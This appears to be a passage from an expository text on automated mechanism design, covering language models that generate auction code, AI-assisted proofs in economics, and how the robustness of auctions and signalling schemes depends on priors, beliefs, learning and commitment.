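A short program is easier to study than a table or a network. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025), in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, had language models write the key part of a mechanism as a few lines of Python. They used FunSearch, an existing system that improves programs by trial and selection. In each round, the system gives the language model one or more earlier functions, sometimes with an instruction to, for example, change a parameter or try a totally different form. The model writes a new function,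 a repair routine makes the resulting mechanism truthful, and a scoring routine tests it on sampled bids. The system stores the function and its score for later rounds.

For one item, the function picks the winner. The auction can be truthful only if a winner who bids more still wins, and a generated function may not guarantee this. Suppose that, against a given rival bid, the function picks bidder 1 for bids between 0.3 and 0.5 and for bids above 0.7. The repair sets bidder 1's price at 0.7, the lowest level above which they always win. If bidder 1 bids 0.4, the function picks them, but their bid is below the price, so nobody gets the item. Auctions that need a lot of repair therefore sell less often and score worse, so the search favours functions that need little.

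Liu, Guo and Conitzer first tested whether the method could rediscover Myerson's virtual value. They asked for a function that scores each bid, told the model that the highest non-negative score would win, and supplied the prior's density f and distribution function F. Starting from a function that always returned 0, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached v − (1 − F)/f after about 200 rounds. GPT-4o and three other stronger models wrote the formula within two rounds and cited Myerson when asked to explain it, so they were probably recalling it. Liu, Guo and Conitzer acknowledge that such recall is of little help with an unsolved problem.

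Sampling error also misdirected the search. Each score was an average over 3,000 samples, so a function that happened to suit the sample sometimes scored higher than the virtual value, although no truthful auction can earn more on average. Scoring each function on several distributions at once did not solve this.

### Returning auction payments

The next test was a problem in which the payments should ideally all go back to the bidders as a group. Suppose four neighbours bid for two parking spaces that they own together. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, the two highest bidders get the spaces and each pays the third-highest bid. With values uniform on [0,1], payments total 0.8 on average. Refunds give nobody a reason to bid untruthfully if each person's refund depends only on the others' bids, but they must never add up to more than the payments. A known rule, designed by hand, refunds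 each person half the lowest of the other three bids, which returns a total of 0.5 on average.

If a generated function refunds too much, the repair deducts the excess equally from everyone's refund, without letting any refund fall below zero. For example, if payments total 0.8 and the function proposes refunds totalling 1.15, each neighbour might lose about 0.09. But neighbours could then affect their own deductions by changing their bids, so the final repair deducts from each neighbour the largest amount that any of their possible bids could have caused.

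In one version of the search, the score was the amount refunded. In another, Liu, Guo and Conitzer first trained a network in the style of RegretNet and scored each function by how closely it matched the network's refunds.

| Method | Average total refund |
|---|---|
| Rule designed by hand | 0.494 |
| Code scored by refunds | 0.584 |
| Code scored by closeness to a network | 0.592 |
| The network itself | 0.625 |

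The code returns about a fifth more than the hand-designed rule, which the search also rediscovered at round 65. But the comparison favours the code, because the search tuned it to uniform values, whereas the hand-designed rule uses no prior and never refunds more than it collects, whatever the values. Without an upper bound, we also can't tell how much more a better rule could return. The code is also only part of the mechanism, since working out a refund also requires running the repair, which searches over every bid the bidder might have made.

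The last test was selling one item to two bidders with correlated values. The generated code earned 0.3857, the same as Myerson's auction with ironing, while RegretNet, which is only approximately truthful, earned 0.3878. One function chose the same winners as an auction with a reserve price of 0.5 but scored higher. Liu, Guo and Conitzer attribute the higher score to different payments after the repair. That is doubtful because two truthful auctions with the same winners must charge the same prices if losers pay nothing.

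### Proofs by AI systems

By 2026, stronger models were also producing proofs. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) concerns how much of the possible gain from trade remains when buyers and sellers have private values. In Myerson's example with one buyer and one seller, the best plan achieves an average gain of 33.3 out of a possible 35. After the researchers had worked on the general problem for several months, GPT-5.5 found a counterexample to a claim they had hoped to prove.

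In August, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved one of their conjectures in a single 30-hour session. The short proof establishes a guarantee of half the possible gain, which is the best possible even with one buyer and one seller. The researchers had supplied notes, conjectures and partial proofs. They then spent weeks making the proof more natural, relating it to earlier work and finding out how far it extends.

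In the random-offerer mechanism for trade between a buyer and a seller, a coin toss decides who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. For *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026), OpenAI's Codex searched numerically for cases in which the mechanism does badly, then inferred formulas for them. The researchers spotted a recurring pattern in these formulas, and GPT helped them prove a tighter limit on what the mechanism can guarantee.

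GPT-6 Pro wrote out the detailed proofs of two theorems by Boyu Liu and colleagues, one on the optimal auction for items with two possible values and one on hardness for a single buyer. It also did much of the technical work on their hardness result for two items. The proof for the optimal auction reduces each bidder's type to the number of items that only that bidder reports as high, then applies Myerson's method to this number.

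In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), Song Zuo, one of MenuNet's designers, and David Woodruff describe a smaller task, in which they asked Google's Gemini to extend a version of the revelation principle from rational bids to all real bids. The original proof relied on the set of possible bids being countable. Gemini's first proofs were rough, but it produced a complete one after several rounds of reviewing its own drafts, with Zuo and Woodruff choosing among them and guiding it. It also extended another theorem without being asked.

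Researchers may not publish the strongest bound an AI system finds. For *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (2026), which compares auctions with and without lotteries, GPT models tuned the numerical constants in some of the proofs. The models also produced other arguments that gave slightly better bounds. The researchers left these arguments out because they were harder to follow and contained no new ideas, and advise readers to treat the published bounds as improvable.

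## When the prior, the players or the commitment are not as assumed

A computed design is optimal only for the problem the designer specified. In practice, a seller has past bids instead of a prior, receivers have beliefs of their own, players may not behave as the model predicts, and the designer may be free to change the rules. When one of these assumptions fails, the loss can be small or total, depending on the design.

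### A prior estimated from data

Truthful bidding remains a dominant strategy in a DSIC auction when the seller's prior is wrong, so the seller loses only revenue. For example, if a seller believes that a buyer's value is uniform on [0,1] and charges 1/2, but the value is really uniform on [0,0.8], expected revenue is 0.1875, about 6 per cent below the optimal 0.2.

Cole and Roughgarden (2015), in *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, asked how many samples of each bidder's past values a seller of one item needs to choose a truthful auction that, on new values, earns at least 1 − ε times the revenue of Myerson's auction for the true distributions. They proved that the necessary and sufficient number of samples is polynomial in the number of bidders and 1/ε, as long as very high values are not too common. Without that condition, no finite number is enough. For example, if a buyer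 values the item at M² with probability 1/M and at 0 otherwise, the best price earns M on average. But when M is very large, all the samples are probably 0, so the seller has to guess M.

Rare high values can also mislead a seller in milder cases. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 with probability 0.001 and otherwise at 1. The best price is 1, which earns 1 per buyer. About 5 per cent of the time, a sample of 50 buyers includes one with value 100. A price of 100 then appears to earn 100/50 = 2 per buyer, so the seller chooses it but actually earns 0.1 on average. The seller can detect this *overfitting* by testing the price on bids not used to choose it.

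Cole and Roughgarden's remedy leaves the highest samples out of the estimate. Guo, Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization*, instead reduce each estimate by roughly its sampling error. If a share q of m samples is at or above some value, they lower q by about √(q(1 − q)/m). For the value 100, q is 0.02 and the error is 0.0198, so the estimated revenue from a price of 100 falls to 0.02. For the value 1, q is 1 and the error is zero, so the estimated revenue from a price of 1 remains 1.

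They then run Myerson's auction for this reduced distribution. If the true values are stochastically higher, the auction earns at least the revenue computed for the reduced distribution, so that figure is very likely a lower bound. This argument does not carry over to several items, where higher values can lower the optimal revenue.

For n bidders with values between 0 and 1, Guo and colleagues need about n/ε² sampled value profiles to get within ε of the optimal revenue. For any regular distributions, they need about n/ε³ to get within a fraction ε of it. With ten bidders and ε = 0.05, that is 4,000 and 80,000 samples, before constants and logarithmic factors. No method can do much better, because in their hardest cases every bidder except one has one of two nearly identical distributions, and the seller must work out which.

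Larger families of mechanisms need more data. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2017), in *A General Theory of Sample Complexity for Multi-Item Profit Maximization*, calculated how many samples are enough for every mechanism in a family to have an average profit on the sample within ε of its expected profit. For menus of ℓ lotteries over m items, about U²ℓm/ε² samples are enough, where U is the highest possible profit. For affine maximisers with n bidders, the bound grows as nᵐ⁺¹, which is about 177,000 for three bidders and ten items. For separate second-price auctions for each item, with reserve prices common to all bidders, the bound depends on the numbers of bidders and items only through U if bidders are additive and their values for different items are independent.

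Small changes in a mechanism can change profit abruptly. In one example from Balcan and colleagues, a buyer values one unit of a good at 6, two at 9 and three at 11. With an entry fee of 1 and a unit price of 2.9, the buyer takes two units and pays 6.8. If the unit price rises to 3.1, the buyer takes one and pays 4.1. For fixed buyer values, profit is linear in the prices between such jumps, and Balcan and colleagues derive their bounds from how these jumps divide up the possible prices.

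A cinema that sets separate prices for children, students and pensioners can earn more than one with a single price, but it has more prices to estimate from the same data. Balcan and colleagues show how to choose the number of groups by weighing profit on the sample against the error bound. Some limit of this kind is necessary because learning a near-optimal auction for several items can take exponentially many samples in general, a result that Guo and colleagues credit to Shaddin Dughmi and others.

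### Correlated values

Crémer and McLean's theorem that a seller can use side bets to collect the whole surplus requires each of a bidder's possible values to come with a different belief. *Assessing the Robustness of Cremer-McLean with Automated Mechanism Design* (Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo, 2015) computes what happens when several values share a belief, in a setting with one buyer and an outside signal correlated with the buyer's value.

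When buyers' distinct beliefs are linearly independent, the best mechanism provably combines a side bet with a reserve price. The bet costs truthful buyers nothing on average but penalises anyone who misreports their belief, so the seller learns the buyer's belief for free. Among buyers who share that belief, the seller can do no better than post the best single price.

For example, suppose a buyer values an item at 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal chance. If the buyer holds a different belief at each value, the seller earns the full average value of 2.5. If the buyer holds one belief at values 1 and 3 and another at values 2 and 4, the seller earns 1.5 from the first pair and 2 from the second, or 1.75 on average. If the buyer holds the same belief at all four values, the seller earns 1.5.

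Albert and colleagues ran this calculation with 50 possible values and 2,500 possible signals. As more values shared each belief, revenue fell quickly from the full surplus towards 55 per cent of it, the share that a single reserve price earns. Random and regularly structured priors gave almost the same result. The gain from correlation therefore depends on distinctions between beliefs that a seller would find hard to estimate.

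A designer who knows each type's beliefs exactly can extract the full surplus under almost every prior. When the designer knows only a set of possible beliefs for each type, *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* finds that full extraction is neither almost always possible nor almost always impossible. Albert, Conitzer and Stone (2017), in *Automated Design of Robust Mechanisms*, propose mechanisms that let a seller use the correlation with only an imprecise estimate of the distribution and still guarantee a minimum performance.

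### A receiver with a different belief

A small error in the prior can ruin a signalling scheme. The prosecutor's optimal scheme for a prior of 0.3 flags every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. If the true prior is 0.29, and the judge knows it, a flagged defendant is guilty with probability 0.29/(0.29 + 0.71 × 3/7), or about 0.488. This is below 0.5, so the judge never convicts, and the conviction rate falls from 0.6 to 0. The best scheme for the true prior would have achieved a conviction rate of 0.58.

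The scheme fails completely because its obedience constraint is tight. A prosecutor who designed for a prior of 0.28 would flag fewer innocent defendants. With a true prior of 0.29, the judge would then convict everyone flagged, and the conviction rate would be about 0.566. A safety margin therefore lowers the conviction rate only slightly, but the prosecutor must know roughly what the judge believes.

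*Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) shows how a designer can learn a receiver's belief over many rounds. The designer knows how often each state occurs and what the receiver wants, but the receiver's belief may be wrong, so data on the states does not reveal it. In one example, a platform charges for a language model by usage and recommends whether a customer should continue with a request.

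Their method is a binary search. Suppose the prosecutor flags every guilty defendant and a fraction q of the innocent ones. The judge convicts flagged defendants if q is at most the odds of guilt, 0.29/0.71, or about 0.408. As the prosecutor tests successive values of q, the judge acquits at 0.5, convicts at 0.25 and 0.375, acquits at 0.4375 and convicts at 0.40625. After these five tests, the prosecutor can safely use q = 0.40625, which gives a conviction rate of 0.578. For problems with more states and actions, Li and Lin adjust the computed scheme so that each recommendation is strictly best for the receiver, with a margin that covers the remaining error.

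A judge who expects more cases may acquit on purpose, to seem more sceptical and get more accurate investigations later. Li and Lin therefore record the judge's response to the first flag under each test, then keep the same scheme for m more rounds and ignore the judge's actions in those rounds. If the judge discounts each future round by a factor γ, they gain at most γᵐ⁺¹/(1 − γ) from a false response. With γ = 0.9, m = 65 keeps this gain below 0.01.

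Over T rounds, the number of tests and the wait after each one both grow as log T, so the total payoff lost while testing grows as log² T. For a million rounds, log² T is about 190, but the constant multiplying it depends on the problem and can be large.

The method fails if the receiver is perfectly patient, because no delay deters lying. Li and Lin prove that the designer's loss must then grow in proportion to T in some problems. Their proof treats the receiver as a buyer. A judge who puts the odds of guilt at r has a payoff proportional to r times the chance of convicting a guilty defendant, minus the chance of convicting an innocent one. A buyer who values an item at r has the same payoff if the first chance is the probability of getting the item and the second is the price. A designer who does not know r is therefore like a seller who does not know the buyer's value. Against a patient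 receiver, learning over many rounds does no better than offering a single menu, and in their example every menu can lose at least 1/16 per round.

### Receivers with other sources, or only experience to go on

Suppose the prior is 0.3 again, but the judge also reads a newspaper that points to guilt for two-thirds of guilty defendants and one-third of innocent ones. After a flag from the original scheme, the judge thinks guilt and innocence equally likely, so the judge follows the newspaper and convicts only half the flagged defendants. The conviction rate falls from 0.6 to 0.3. A prosecutor who knew about the newspaper would flag fewer innocent defendants, making a flagged defendant twice as likely to be guilty as innocent. The judge would then convict every flagged defendant regardless of the newspaper, for a conviction rate of 0.45.

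*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) shows how a sender can learn about such a source without seeing it. The sender varies the belief its own signal creates and records how often the receiver acts in each state. In the example, the conviction rate for guilty defendants jumps from 0 to 2/3 when that belief reaches 1/3, and from 2/3 to 1 when it reaches 2/3. Where each jump occurs shows when a newspaper verdict changes the judge's decision, and the size of the jump shows how often that verdict appears.

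Over T rounds, the average loss per round falls as T^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The method applies to receivers who have two actions and an outside source that stays the same. The sender must know the prior, both sides' payoffs and how many different signals the source can send. Computing the final scheme takes exponential time.

Receivers may also not know the scheme and have to infer it from past cases. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, model a receiver who learns the true state after each round and counts how often each signal came with each state. The prosecutor's original scheme does badly with such a judge, with a conviction rate that stays near 0.3 however much experience the judge has. On average, exactly half the flagged defendants are guilty, so in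 any long record the guilty share is below half about half the time, and the judge then acquits.

If the prosecutor instead flags fewer innocent defendants, so that 60 per cent of those flagged are guilty, half of all defendants are flagged. After 100 flagged cases, there is only about a 2 per cent chance that fewer than half of the flagged defendants in the judge's record were guilty, so the conviction rate is about 0.49.

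Probine and colleagues bound the sender's loss from this kind of learning. The bound falls with the square root of the number of rounds. It rises with the number of signals, and as the beliefs they create get closer to the point where the receiver would change their mind. A receiver can need more data than a follower in a Stackelberg game, because the receiver has to learn a distribution for each signal rather than just one. Probine and colleagues also optimised schemes directly against learning receivers, which for safety alerts produced schemes with fewer signals and clearer choices.

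### Followers who feign their preferences

A leader who learns a follower's payoffs by watching their responses gives the follower a reason to respond misleadingly. In Conitzer's game, the leader's best commitment gives the leader 2.5 and the follower 0.5. Suppose the follower always answers L, as if L were better whatever the leader did. The leader's best commitment is then U, and each player gets 1. This doubles the follower's payoff and eliminates the leader's gain from commitment.

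*Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) builds on a result by Georgios Birmpas and others. They showed that, with suitable false payoffs, the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least their *maximin value*, the most the leader can guarantee against a hostile opponent. In Conitzer's game that value is 1.

The follower does not even need to know the leader's payoffs at first. Chen and colleagues prove that the follower can find the most profitable lie in a polynomial number of attempts by pretending to have various payoffs and observing the leader's commitments. On an online platform, a user could do this by opening several accounts. The leader would have trouble noticing, because the follower always acts consistently with the payoffs they pretend to have.

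Computing the leader's best defence is NP-hard in general. Chen and colleagues cite work by Nika Haghtalab and others in which a leader who is more patient than the follower can induce truthful responses. *Learning to Lead* (2025) studies the same problem in Myerson's general model, where agents also have private types. The principal must give far-sighted agents a reason to report as if only the current round mattered, while learning which mechanism is best. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) shows how a principal can learn players' payoffs by offering payments and sending signals, provided the players use no-regret learning, described below.

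### Steering players towards the right equilibrium

A computed design may have several equilibria, and players who learn by experience can settle on a bad one. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, study a mediator who pays players to move to a better one. They assume only that the players are *no-regret learners*, whose average payoff is eventually at least as high as that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight.

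Suppose two hunters each hunt either stag or hare. Hare is worth 1/2 whatever the other hunter does. Stag is worth 1 if both choose it and 0 otherwise. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and another for both to hunt hare, and hunters who start with hare may never leave it. The mediator offers a small payment α to anyone who hunts stag, plus 1 if the other hunter chooses hare. Stag is now better by 1/2 + α whatever the other hunter does, so both learn to choose it. Once they do, the mediator pays each of them only α per round.

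Zhang and colleagues prove that the same rule works for any equilibrium in which players do not randomise, in any game where everyone moves once. Over T rounds, both the average payment and the distance from the target equilibrium shrink as T^(−1/4). For two players whose regret after T rounds is √T, each is guaranteed to be at most about 0.06 after 100 million rounds. The total paid still grows without limit, and no fixed total budget is enough, because players whose regret may grow with time can ignore any fixed sum and keep playing the bad equilibrium in all but finitely many rounds.

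Players are harder to steer in games with several moves if the mediator sees only the moves they actually make. The mediator may then have to offer money at points that play rarely reaches, and these offers must be large to influence the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed cap on the payment per round works for all such games. Steering works if the cap can grow as T^(1/8), where T is the number of rounds. However, the average payment and the distance from the target then shrink only as T^(−1/8), so halving them takes 256 times as many rounds.

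To reach an equilibrium in which players randomise, the mediator may also need to recommend actions. With recommendations, it can steer players to any Bayes correlated equilibrium, including those that a computed signalling scheme produces. The mediator must know the game but need not know the target in advance. If it sees the players' full strategies, it can compute the best equilibrium while steering towards it, at a rate of T^(−1/6).

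### A designer who can change the rules

Without commitment, the designer can revise the rules after seeing the reports or the other players' moves, and everyone expects this. A seller who can charge any price up to the winner's report will charge the full report. With two bidders, this is a first-price auction without a reserve, which earns 1/3 instead of the 5/12 possible with commitment. A single buyer would report a value near zero, so the seller would earn almost nothing instead of 1/4. Competition between bidders therefore preserves much of the revenue that the seller would lose without commitment.

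In the divorce example, an arbitrator free to change their mind would never burn the painting, so both spouses would always claim strong attachment to it. The arbitrator would learn nothing from the claims, and average total utility would fall from 32.5 to 21.6, the same as if the arbitrator had ignored them.

| Design | Designer's payoff with commitment | What the designer would change | Payoff without commitment |
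|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, price of 1/2 | 0.25 | Accept any lower report | About 0 |
| Two bidders, reserve of 1/2 | 0.417 | Charge the winner's full report and ignore the reserve | 0.333 |
| Two-day sale | 0.8 | Charge again for tomorrow's item | 0.6, if each day's price still binds |
| Divorce settlement (BIC) | 32.5 | Never burn the painting | 21.6 |
| Prosecutor's scheme | 0.6 | Flag every defendant | 0 |
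| Conitzer's game | 2.5 | Play U after the follower plays R | 1 |

Correlated equilibrium depends less on commitment, because the players commit to nothing and follow the mediator's recommendations out of self-interest. In Aumann's game, each player still has an expected payoff of 10/3 without a commitment from the mediator, if the mediator has no stake in the result and so no reason to change the draw.

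A public record can sometimes replace commitment. Suppose the judge learns the truth after every case and convicts flagged defendants only while at least half of those flagged so far have proved guilty. If the prosecutor flags everyone, the guilty share will soon fall below half and convictions will stop. To keep winning convictions, the prosecutor must flag no more than about one innocent defendant for each guilty one. With a prior probability of guilt of 0.3, the long-run conviction rate is then at most 0.6, the same as under full commitment. This works only if the truth comes out and the prosecutor cares enough about future cases to protect the record.
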